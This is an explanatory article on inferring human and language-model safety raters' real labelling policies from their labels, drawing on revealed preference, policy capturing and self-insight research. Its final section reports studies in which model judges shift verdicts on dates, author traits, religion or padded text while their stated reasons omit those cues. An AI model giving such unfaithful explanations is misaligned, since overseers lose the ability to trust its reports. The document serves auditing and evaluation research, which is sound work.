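# Inferring raters' safety policies from their labels when their stated reasons are unreliable

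## Written policies, labels, and the rules raters actually follow

People and language models label large amounts of AI output, and developers use the labels to train and test new systems. These labellers are called raters, or "annotators" in many papers. A rater reads an item, usually a user's prompt with one or two responses, and decides whether the response is safe or which of the two is safer. Developers define what counts as safe in a written policy, and they sometimes ask raters to explain their decisions. But a rater's labels may follow a different rule from the one in the policy or the explanation, so researchers have to infer the rule from the labels. They use methods that economists and psychologists developed decades ago to study shoppers and clinicians.

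DICES-350 is a dataset of 350 conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. A group of 123 people rated each conversation. Their job was to judge the model's response, so a refusal should count as safe whatever the user asked for. Yet *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) found that some raters systematically marked conversations unsafe when the user had behaved harmfully and the model had responded safely. Such a rater might say, and believe, that she judges only the response, even though her labels suggest otherwise.

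Her stated reason, her account of how she decides, agrees with the written policy. Her rater policy, the rule her labels actually follow, differs from both because it gives weight to the prompt. An auditor who read only her stated reason would find nothing wrong.

The written policy, the rater policy, and the stated reason can also disagree in other ways. Another rater believes that no conversation with a malicious user is safe, says so openly, and labels accordingly. His stated reason matches his rater policy, but both depart from the written policy, and a short talk about the instructions might be enough to fix this. A third rater's labels track the content of the response exactly as the instructions require, but the rater explains them by the model's tone, because tone is what comes to mind afterwards. A manager who dismissed this rater over the worthless explanation would lose good labels.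 Such cases are plausible, since researchers have found that both people and language models can misdescribe how they reached a decision.

### Labels, and the function behind them

The simpler kind of label marks one response as safe or unsafe. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two widely used safety datasets, pair prompts with responses and attach such labels. WildGuardMix labels the prompt and the response separately. Oesterling and colleagues point out that many other safety datasets contain both texts but only one label, which can cause the same confusion as in the DICES example. Developers use safe-or-unsafe labels to fine-tune models and to train guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that check a system's output before a user sees it. In testing, developers use the labels to calculate a failure rate, the share of a model's responses that raters mark unsafe.

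The other kind of label is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these choices to train language models. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in three stages. First, raters choose the response they prefer from each pair. Next, a reward model, which assigns a score to any response, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then fine-tune the language model to produce responses that score highly. Developers also test a new model by counting how often raters prefer its responses to an older model's.

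Comparisons and safety verdicts carry different information. The winner of a comparison may still be unsafe, and a pair of "unsafe" verdicts doesn't show which response is worse. Comparisons can also hide a rater's error that would show up in verdicts. The rater who penalizes the model for the prompt would probably go unnoticed if she only compared responses, because both responses follow the same prompt and her dislike of it counts equally against each.

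A rater's policy can be written as a function from items to labels, whether the labels are verdicts or comparisons. For verdicts, Oesterling and colleagues write it as m: X → {0, 1}, where X is the set of all possible texts, 0 means safe and 1 means unsafe. The label on item x_i is then y_i = m(x_i). For comparisons, the function takes a prompt and two responses and returns one of the responses. The rater need not know the function or consult anything like a rule. The function also covers items the rater has never seen, but a researcher has labels for only a few hundred or a few thousand items. Many different functions fit any such set of labels, and most of the difficulty in inferring a policy comes from this.

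A strict function also returns the same label every time, but a rater who labels the same borderline item on Monday and again on Thursday may well disagree with herself. A more realistic version therefore returns the probability that this rater marks this item unsafe.

### What choices reveal

In a 1938 article, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced the concept now known as revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they do. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. If a shopper can afford either basket A or basket B and buys A, her choice reveals a preference for A. If prices then change so that she can no longer afford A and she buys B, we can infer without asking her that she is worse off, because she has ended up with a basket she earlier passed over. This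 inference assumes that her tastes stay the same. If she later buys B while she can still afford A, either her tastes have changed or she never had a firm preference between the two.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson proposed to define preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, rather than only infer it from choice. Most economists did not go that far. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) describes revealed preference as a broad programme that contains several sharply different theories.

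The old quarrel matters for raters because it separates a rater's policy from what the rater values or believes about harm, two things that are easy to confuse. The policy is the pattern of labels the rater would give, so Samuelson's austere definition, which refers only to behaviour, suits it well. Labels are only partial evidence of the rater's values and beliefs, which are facts about the rater's mind.

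Labels may be poor evidence of what raters value. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no settled preference for a label to reveal. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". In two datasets of human feedback, they also found that raters' inconsistency leans in particular directions, so it does not cancel out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This does not prove that the removed raters had no preferences, since people who waver can also hold unusual views, but the figure is large enough that researchers should check how consistent a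 rater's labels are before inferring values from them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse response, probably do reflect stable preferences.

### Policy capturing

Psychologists came to the same problem by studying expert judgment. Kenneth Hammond studied how clinicians use information such as a patient's test scores to reach a diagnosis. In *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) trace much of the research now called "policy capturing" to his work. In policy capturing, researchers collect an expert's judgments on many cases and fit a simple formula that predicts them.

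Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the method. He restricted the information so that every case consisted of the same few numbers, and he described the judgment as a weighted sum of them:

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + A_kX_k

Each X is a piece of information and each A is the weight that makes the sum track the judgments most closely. Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated the same people again several days later. For one judge, the best weighted sum correlated .948 with the judgments, while the reliability of the judgments themselves was only .876. The formula described this judge almost completely, and predicted the ratings better than the judge's own second attempt did. For the other judge, the correlation was .829, and about 18% of the variation remained outside the formula after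 Hoffman allowed for the judge's unreliability, so the weighted sum was a decent approximation.

Ten years later, Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether such formulas could outperform the people they came from. He used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had given 861 psychiatric patients, from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. He fitted one formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than they had. Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians make random errors when they get tired, bored or distracted, while a formula keeps the systematic part of their judgments and applies it the same way every time.

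The advantage was small, as the average correlation with the true diagnosis rose only from .28 to .31. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better, at .35. Safety labels can seldom be checked against anything like a hospital diagnosis, so the result is weak support for replacing raters with formulas. It better supports treating a rater's policy as the steady part of their labels, without trying to account for every individual label.

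Hoffman wrote that even if a formula predicted every judgment perfectly, one could not conclude that it had "discovered" the mental process. For example, if a judge's ratings fit J = X + Y, they fit J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) just as well, because the two expressions are equal for positive values. No number of ratings could show which calculation the judge performs, if the judge performs either. He described this situation with the word "paramorphic", which he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, and a chemist's formula is correct for both, but their crystals differ in ways that the formula leaves out. Goldberg thought there was little dispute about how well regression formulas predict clinicians' judgments, but he thought using them to explain how clinicians combine information was probably somewhat inappropriate.

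Hoffman's two equations agree on every possible case, so failing to tell them apart would cause no problems for someone who works with safety labels. But two rules can also agree on every item in a dataset and disagree on the next one. If every harmful prompt in a dataset had drawn a harmful response, a rater who judged the whole conversation and a rater who judged only the response would have produced identical labels. DICES distinguishes the two rules because it contains harmful prompts with safe responses.

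### The logistic model

Hoffman's judges read a handful of numbers and gave a rating on a scale. A safety rater reads free text and answers yes or no, so the formula needs two changes. The researcher first has to turn the text into features, which are describable properties of an item such as "the response names a weapon", each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. This is a real loss of control. Hoffman knew everything his judges had to go on, whereas a rater may react to something in the text for which the researcher has no feature. The weighted sum then has to become a probability, which is what the logistic model does:

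P(unsafe) = σ(b + Σ w_j x_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

x_j is the value of feature j and w_j is its weight. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of "unsafe" divided by the chance of "safe". Zero means the two labels are equally likely, a positive value favours "unsafe", and a negative value favours "safe". The bias term b is the log-odds when no feature is present. Oesterling and colleagues fit a version of this model with no negative weights, which they count among their "annotator policy models". Its bias term naturally comes out negative, so the model treats an item as safe unless its features add enough weight to outweigh the bias.

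In an invented example, the rater who says she judges only the response has b = −3, a weight of 3.5 on the feature "the user asks for something harmful", and a weight of 4 on the feature "the response gives harmful help".

| Item | Log-odds | Odds of "unsafe" | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, harmless response | −3 | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |
| Harmful prompt, refusal | −3 + 3.5 = 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
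| Harmless prompt, harmful response | −3 + 4 = 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Harmful prompt, harmful response | −3 + 3.5 + 4 = 4.5 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

If she really judged only the response, the weight on the prompt would be zero and the refusal's probability would stay at 5%. The weight of 3.5 measures the gap between her policy and her account of it. Adding 3.5 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e^3.5, or about 33, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The harmful prompt raises the probability from 5% to 62% for a harmless response, but only from 73% to 99% for a harmful one. Comparing weights in percentage points instead of log-odds is therefore misleading.

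The model also assumes that features add up independently. If a rater objects to a change of subject only when the user has just said something false, the researcher has to add a feature for the combination. Adding such features does not always improve the fit. Hoffman describes a psychologist who said that he looked for patterns among scores. A formula built to that description, with some scores multiplied together, correlated .88 with his judgments, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91.

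A fitted weight also does not always measure how much a feature mattered to the rater. In Hoffman's example, two pieces of information correlate .707 with each other, but the first correlates .40 with the judgments and the second does not correlate with them at all. Ordinary regression gives the first a weight of .80 and the second a weight of −.566, even if the judge never saw the second. For weighted sums, Hoffman proposed multiplying each weight by that item's correlation with the judgments and dividing by the share of variance the whole formula explains, which gives 1 and 0 in this case. Prompts and responses are prone to the same problem because harmful requests and harmful answers tend to occur together, and a dataset with few refusals gives the model little evidence for separating their effects.

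## Checking whether a human rater's reasons can be trusted

If a rater says she judges only the response, but the model fitted to her labels puts weight on the user's prompt, either her account or the model may be wrong. Psychologists use the term self-insight for how closely the factors a person says influenced their judgments match the factors inferred from those judgments. Measuring it takes little more than a batch of labels and a short questionnaire. Interpreting the result is harder, and psychologists have disagreed for almost fifty years about how much people know about their own decisions.

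### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

The rater labels the items first and answers questions about them afterwards. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices, because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights takes many. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. The same order makes sense for safety labels, since a rater who expects the question may label with her answer in mind.

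The rater then gets a list of features and scores each one for how much it counted, say from 0 to 100. The list has to contain the same features as the researcher's model. The researcher fits the logistic model to her labels and divides each set of weights by its largest member, so that both run from 0 to 1. Here are invented results for the rater who gives weight to the prompt without knowing it:

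| Feature | Fitted weight | Fitted, rescaled | Stated, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response gives harmful help | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The user asks for something harmful | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| The response insults someone | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The response gives medical advice | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| The response changes the subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the last two columns is .53, and the average gap is about 0.2. Both figures make her look somewhat unreliable about every feature, when she is nearly exact about four and completely wrong about the fifth. The correlation also depends on which features the researcher lists. Adding ten more that she ignores, and correctly says she ignores, would raise it to .75 without any change in what she knows about herself. It is better to read the table row by row before quoting a summary.

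The researcher can also use the rater's stated weights to predict her labels. Most of the errors will be on refusals of harmful requests, which are safe according to the stated weights but which she often marks unsafe. The predictions will therefore be poor if the dataset contains many refusals. If it contains almost none, the stated weights will predict her labels about as well as the fitted weights, and the test will miss the mismatch between her stated reasons and how she labels refusals.

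### What a mismatch can show

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that comparing a person's judgments with their description of their policy involves two attempts to recover that policy, one from each source. When the results disagree, the person may lack self-insight, or one of the attempts may have failed. Rakow refers to two criteria that the psychologists Newell and Shanks use for tests of awareness, relevance and sensitivity. Roughly, a test is relevant if its questions concern the information that drove the decision, and sensitive if it gives people a fair chance to report what they know.

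Inferring a policy from labels can fail when the model lacks a feature that the rater used. Suppose a rater marks sarcastic responses unsafe, and the researcher has no feature for sarcasm. If harmful prompts tend to draw sarcastic responses, the model will put the weight on harmful prompts instead. When the rater says, correctly, that she ignored the prompt, the fitted weights will make her statement look false.

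The formula can also have the wrong form. Morris and colleagues found that a weighted sum with graded weights best described only 40% of their participants. The others used shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. Earlier studies of self-insight assumed that everyone used the weighted sum, which probably distorted their picture of what people knew.

A rater might say on the questionnaire that instructions for making a bomb matter more to her than anything else. This may accurately describe how she would label such instructions, but if no item in the batch contained any, her labels give no evidence of it.

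A rater's stated reasons can match her labels even if she doesn't know how she decides, because a rater who follows the written policy can recite it. Some experiments therefore ask observers to describe another person's policy. If their descriptions are as accurate as the person's own, the person's description didn't require self-knowledge.

### Answers that change

Some of the mismatch comes from people's own inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this inconsistency in moral choices. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. They made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions spread over no more than two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients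 reordered each time so that participants would not remember them.

The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same comparison around 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly split. When a person gives two different answers to the same comparison, no set of weights can predict both, so even a rater with perfect self-insight would show some mismatch on borderline items.

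People's policies also drifted. Participants with stable answers tended to rely more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. So a rater's account at the end may describe her latest labels better than it describes the whole set. Asking about a recent batch, and fitting the model only to that batch, reduces the problem but leaves fewer labels to fit.

Keswani and colleagues then compared what people said had mattered with what their choices showed. They measured the latter with SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its features. SHAP adapts a method from game theory for sharing joint winnings fairly among players. Start from the model's average prediction, reveal an item's features one at a time, and record how far each one moves the prediction. The amount can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. For a logistic model whose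 features vary independently, the result on the log-odds scale is simple:

SHAP value of feature j = w_j (x_j − x̄_j)

Here x̄_j is the average value of the feature in the dataset. The feature's importance is the average absolute SHAP value over all the items, so it depends on the feature's weight and how much the feature varies. A feature with a weight of 2 that is present in half the items has an importance of 1. A feature with a weight of 4 that is present in one item out of twenty has an importance of 0.38. A rater who says the rare feature matters more to her is right about the weights, but SHAP will rank it lower.

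The 132 people who completed all five sessions scored each feature's influence on a seven-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". The gap between these scores and the SHAP values appears to have been widest among people with stable answers, rather than those who kept changing them, which Keswani and colleagues call surprising. They think the people with stable answers decided on very few features but still reported several others as relevant. The less stable participants used many features and reported many, so the features they reported were closer to the ones they used.

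The evidence that consistent people know themselves less well is weak. The difference between the groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and it was not significant when people ranked the features or described their strategy in writing. The scale may also explain part of the gap. Someone who decides almost entirely on the life years a patient would gain might give that feature the top score of 3 and the other seven a 1 each. Only 30% of her total would then go to the feature that determines nearly all her decisions, even though she identified it correctly. Still, these results give researchers no grounds to assume that a rater who labels consistently also gives accurate reasons.

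### Evidence that people misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Safety raters face a similar layout when they compare two responses side by side. A rater who tends to favor the response on the right is unlikely to say so, and the researcher can detect this bias only by varying the positions of the responses.

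People also credit things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. A rater could likewise cite a vivid detail, such as the name of a weapon, that had no effect on the label.

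In the most informative of these experiments, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about a job applicant and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five facts about her, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Afterwards the readers estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating, while observers who had never seen a file guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments. The readers' estimates correlated .94 with the true effects for intelligence, but only −.31, .14 and .11 for likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The observers' guesses were about as accurate as the readers' estimates on all four ratings.

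Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who are asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible instead of looking inward. Their answers are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. It is common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence, so both readers and observers identified that cause correctly.

The experiments leave room for doubt. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they turned out to be poor at predicting which facts would have an effect. They also concede that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. A weakness that matters more for raters is that each reader saw only one version of the file. Readers could know how the spilled coffee had changed their ratings only if they knew how they would have rated the same woman without it, and the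 researchers could tell only by comparing group averages. A safety rater sees hundreds of items, some with harmful prompts and some without, and so has comparisons that these readers lacked.

Choice blindness experiments show how easily people can produce a reason after the fact. An experimenter asks someone to choose between two options, secretly swaps them, and asks why they chose as they did. People often miss the swap and defend the option they rejected. They never chose that option, so their reasons cannot describe how they chose it. The effect presumably has limits. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, joke that people have truly stable preferences when they must decide between cake and death. A rater who marks a recipe for nerve gas unsafe faces a similarly clear choice, so her reason for that label deserves more trust than her reason for a borderline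 one.

Professional training does not guarantee that people report their reasons accurately either. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) recorded which pieces of information 30 British family doctors looked at while deciding on prescriptions. The doctors' ratings of what had influenced them resembled what they had looked at, but not what a statistical analysis of their decisions showed they had used. The doctors may have known what they had paid attention to and assumed it had influenced their decisions. A rater who studies every response closely and only glances at the prompt could make the same mistake.

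### Evidence that people know their own weights

People may know more about their policies than they can put into numbers. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), participants could often recognize the weights fitted to their own judgments, even though they were bad at stating their weights. A safety researcher could run the same test by showing a rater several fitted policies and asking which is hers. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test, in which 32 family doctors tried to pick their own policy out of a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying their stated policies than the policies researchers had fitted to their decisions.

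Morris and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that people can accurately report how they make choices. Their participants chose between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, with nine attributes of each option shown in a table, and then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in another, and .57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still .75 and .82.

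The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was .44, and the senior faculty among them guessed .32. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research on unreliable self-reports as one reason to infer safety policies from labels instead of asking raters. The result for homes makes it hard to maintain that self-reports are unreliable in general, but their other reason, that collecting explanations is expensive, still holds.

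Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. A rater might therefore be able to say that insults and medical advice both affect her labels, but not whether either one alone is enough for an "unsafe" label.

In Morris and colleagues' experiments, observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's policy accurately. The observers' weights correlated with the fitted weights at about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below what the people themselves achieved without a bonus. The two bodies of evidence conflict on this point. Nisbett and Wilson can explain accurate reports, since size and location are plausible reasons for choosing a home, but they cannot as easily explain why people know their own weights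 better than an observer who has seen every choice.

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that people could instead be drawing on things they already knew about themselves, such as a dislike of small homes. The distinction hardly matters to someone auditing labels, because in either case a person's report contains information that an outsider would struggle to get from the same choices.

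People also seem to be partly aware of influences they would rather not have. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 classic biases, including the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of particular traits. Participants' reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated .3 to .45 with its actual effect. This accuracy is well above the near-zero level in the job-applicant study, but too low for a researcher to rely on a rater's claim that she was unbiased.

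### Reasons written for pay

Paid raters have motives that the people choosing homes did not. If a manager checks explanations against the written policy, raters are safest citing the policy. A rater who marks a refusal unsafe because the user's request disgusted her may write that the response "fails to discourage harm". She may believe this explanation, since the written policy gives her rules she can use to explain her own judgments. Nisbett and Wilson list explicit rules among the sources of people's theories about their own behaviour, and give the example of a driver who says he stopped because the light changed.

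An auditor who wants to know what raters actually do should ask for their reasons separately from any performance check and tell them that their answers will not affect their pay. It also helps to ask where they think the written policy gives the wrong answer. A rater who believes that no conversation with a malicious user is safe can then say so without disguising that belief as an interpretation of the rules.

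A rater can also have a chatbot write the explanation. If she gives it only the item and her label, the chatbot has no more information about her reasons than any outsider, and less than Morris's observers, who had seen 100 of the other person's choices. It can justify "safe" or "unsafe" with equal fluency. The explanation will probably be clear and fit the policy, so an auditor who grades explanations on clarity and fit may reward the ones that contain the least information about the rater. Several raters may also appear to think alike only because they used the same chatbot.

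Besides trying to detect chatbot prose, the researcher can have a chatbot write reasons for the same items and labels, then test whether the rater's explanations predict her labels on other items better than the chatbot's reasons do. If they do not, they add no information beyond the labels, whoever wrote them. This test works only if the rater chose the labels herself. If she had a chatbot choose them too, the researcher will recover the chatbot's policy, and whether a model's explanations match its labels is a separate problem.

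### When human reasons are more reliable

A rater's reasons are most believable when they concern something visible in the item that she was deliberately looking for. Morris's experiments listed each home's attributes by name, and the researchers warn that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has named for them. Safety items are ordinary text with no such list, so a rater may accurately report that she penalizes instructions for making weapons without knowing that she also penalizes long responses. If she denies that features such as length, tone or position on the screen influence her, her labels are much better evidence than her denial.

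The timing and wording of the questions also matter. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people seconds or minutes after a judgment, and allowed that people might do better if coached to watch their thoughts as they decided. Morris's participants at least knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, which may be one reason they did so well. Raters will probably do better with specific questions about a recent batch than with a general question about how they judge safety. It is also safer to ask them for the most important features than for every relevant one, because the most consistent people in the kidney study may have named too many.

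The average accuracy of raters' accounts is a poor guide to how accurate any one rater's account is. In Morris's studies, the accuracy of people's accounts of their own choices ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted who would be accurate, including reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice, and people's own ratings of how introspective they were. A developer therefore cannot identify raters with good self-insight by interviewing them or asking how well they know themselves, and has to compare each rater's account with that rater's labels.

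## Checking whether a language model's reasons for its labels can be trusted

A researcher can ask a model rater, like a human one, how much weight it gives each consideration and compare its answers with the weights fitted to its labels. The researcher can also test a model more directly, by changing one detail of an item and seeing whether the label changes. This is hard to do with people because they remember items they have judged, but a model starts each new session with no memory of the last. If the label changes, the detail made the difference, and the model ought to include it in its stated reason.

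AI researchers call a written reason faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, even if the reason is a bad one. For example, "I chose this response because it came first" is a bad reason for a safety label, but it is faithful if the order of the responses determined the choice.

### The cue-swap test

Take a pair of responses to a question about mixing cleaning products. The test has five steps:

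1. Add a label to each response that has nothing to do with its content, such as a note that response 1 dates from 2025 and response 2 from 1950.
2. Ask the model which response is better and why.
3. Start a new session, show the same responses in the same order with the labels swapped, and ask again.
4. Do this for every pair and count how many verdicts changed.
5. Count how many of the written reasons mention the label.

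The responses stay in the same order, so a habit of picking the first one can't cause a change in the verdict. Researchers usually also set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Models can still vary a little between runs, so it is worth repeating some prompts without a swap to see how many verdicts change anyway.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six models. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations of factual topics, and 100 pairs of short pieces from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The labels gave a date, a source (a person, an expert, a language model or unknown), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Each model returned its choice and a brief explanation.

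With date labels on ELI5, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30%, and none of its reasons mentioned a date. Qwen3-235B shifted about as much, by 32%, but mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons. On LitBench, mentions were rare for every model:

| Model | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 0% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 1% | 19% | 3% |
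| Gemma 3 27B | 31% | 0% | 35% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29% | 5% | 74% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71% | 0% | 65% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14% | 0% | 46% | 5.5% |

A date can be relevant. Medical advice from 1950 is probably worse than advice from 2025, so a rater who cannot check the facts might sensibly prefer the newer answer. The date is harder to defend as a reason for choosing between short stories, where Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71%. Even where the date was a sensible reason for the choice, the model's stated reasons should have mentioned it.

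### What the shift measures

The study's text defines the shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap places, but the table captions define it as the difference in how often the model picks the first response under the two labellings. The tables must contain the difference, because some of their values are negative, which a share can't be.

The gap between the two definitions can be large. An earlier study with the same lead author, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gives the underlying rates for GPT-4o on ELI5. The model chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the new date, and in 42 when it had the old one. The difference is 30 points, but very different numbers of changed verdicts could produce it:

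| Pairs out of 100 | Fewest possible changes | Most possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same response chosen both times | 70 | 14 |
| "New" response chosen both times | 30 | 58 |
| "Old" response chosen both times | 0 | 28 |

The published 30% is therefore a minimum. For the gender labels, the differences ranged only from about −6 to +4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the models are effectively insensitive to gender. A model that favoured women's writing on some prompts and men's on others would also produce small differences, so supporting that conclusion requires counting how many verdicts changed.

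Small shifts also need a significance test. McNemar's test, the usual choice for paired yes-or-no data, compares the number of changes in each direction. In *The Silent Judge*, Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 4 points towards newer stories. Four changed verdicts, all in the same direction, could produce this shift, and if both directions were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight.

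Neither model in *The Silent Judge* ever mentioned a label, whether the label gave a date or a source. This supports the later study less than it seems to, because the two papers report almost the same figures for GPT-4o and probably share some data.

### Whether brief reasons merely leave things out

The models had little space to explain their labels, and any explanation of a sentence or two will leave something out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise this objection to a related test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. In that test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. If the model switches to A without mentioning the professor, its reasoning may be incomplete rather than false.

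If brevity is to blame, more attempts should eventually turn up a mention. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 answers with reasoning for each question and estimated the chance that at least one attempt in k would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For the professor hint, one small model reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer, extra attempts helped little with these three models and somewhat more with Qwen-3-32B, a larger model that reasons at length before it answers.

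Brevity may therefore explain some of the failure to mention professors, but much less of the failure to mention metadata. Even at 0.9, any single attempt may be unlikely to mention the hint. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning it, a 13% chance would be enough to reach 0.9 in 16 attempts, and an auditor who reads one reason per label would miss the hint 87% of the time.

The cue-swap results offer a simpler reply to the objection. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. It never mentioned the author's age, which shifted them by 17 points. The prompt and the room for an explanation were the same in both cases, so lack of space cannot explain why it never mentioned age. Ethnicity may have had a larger effect than the 3 points suggest, because changes in opposite directions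 could have cancelled out.

To settle the matter for a particular rater, a researcher can ask the model for every factor that affected its choice, or ask directly how much the date counted. If the model still denies that the date mattered, brevity can't explain the denial. A direct question might also lead the model to blame the date even if it had no effect, so the researcher should also ask about some labels that the date didn't affect.

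### Reasoning that comes before the verdict

In the prompts for the two cue-swap studies, the choice came before the reason. A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so the written reason could not have contributed to the choice. Many newer models instead produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether such reasoning affects the answer. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor hint and placed it after the same question without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore affected the answer, but an auditor could read it without learning why the model had argued for that answer.

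Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences in the reasoning of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and QwQ-32B, that decided on job applications, loans and university admissions. They changed one fact about an applicant at a time and used McNemar's test to check whether decisions moved more in one direction than the other. They then searched for mentions of the changed fact only in pairs where the decision had changed. This improves on the cue-swap studies, which averaged over all reasons. Qwen3-235B's 57%, for instance, may come largely from pairs whose verdict stayed the same.

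Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem, then decided that good credit outweighed the same debts when the application mentioned a different religion. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own.

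The hidden effects were mostly small, around 3 to 5 points in the hiring task. The models also often cited what had influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues list every factor that was hidden in at least one model. When they did not count a listed factor as hidden in another model, 83% of the time this was because that model had cited it.

More structured reasoning does not necessarily help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models compare two summaries of a document, which in most experiments were paraphrases with the same content. Padding one summary with redundant text raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 points, and by 9 to 14 points when the models first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. A list of criteria may give a model more ways to praise the longer text.

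A stricter procedure limited the gain from padding a summary to at most 2 points. The models first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations but no verdict, and then scored the summaries using only those notes. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the procedure also made the models declare far more ties. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but if a model calls almost everything a tie, padding has few verdicts to change. The benefit could therefore be smaller for pairs in which one response really is safer.

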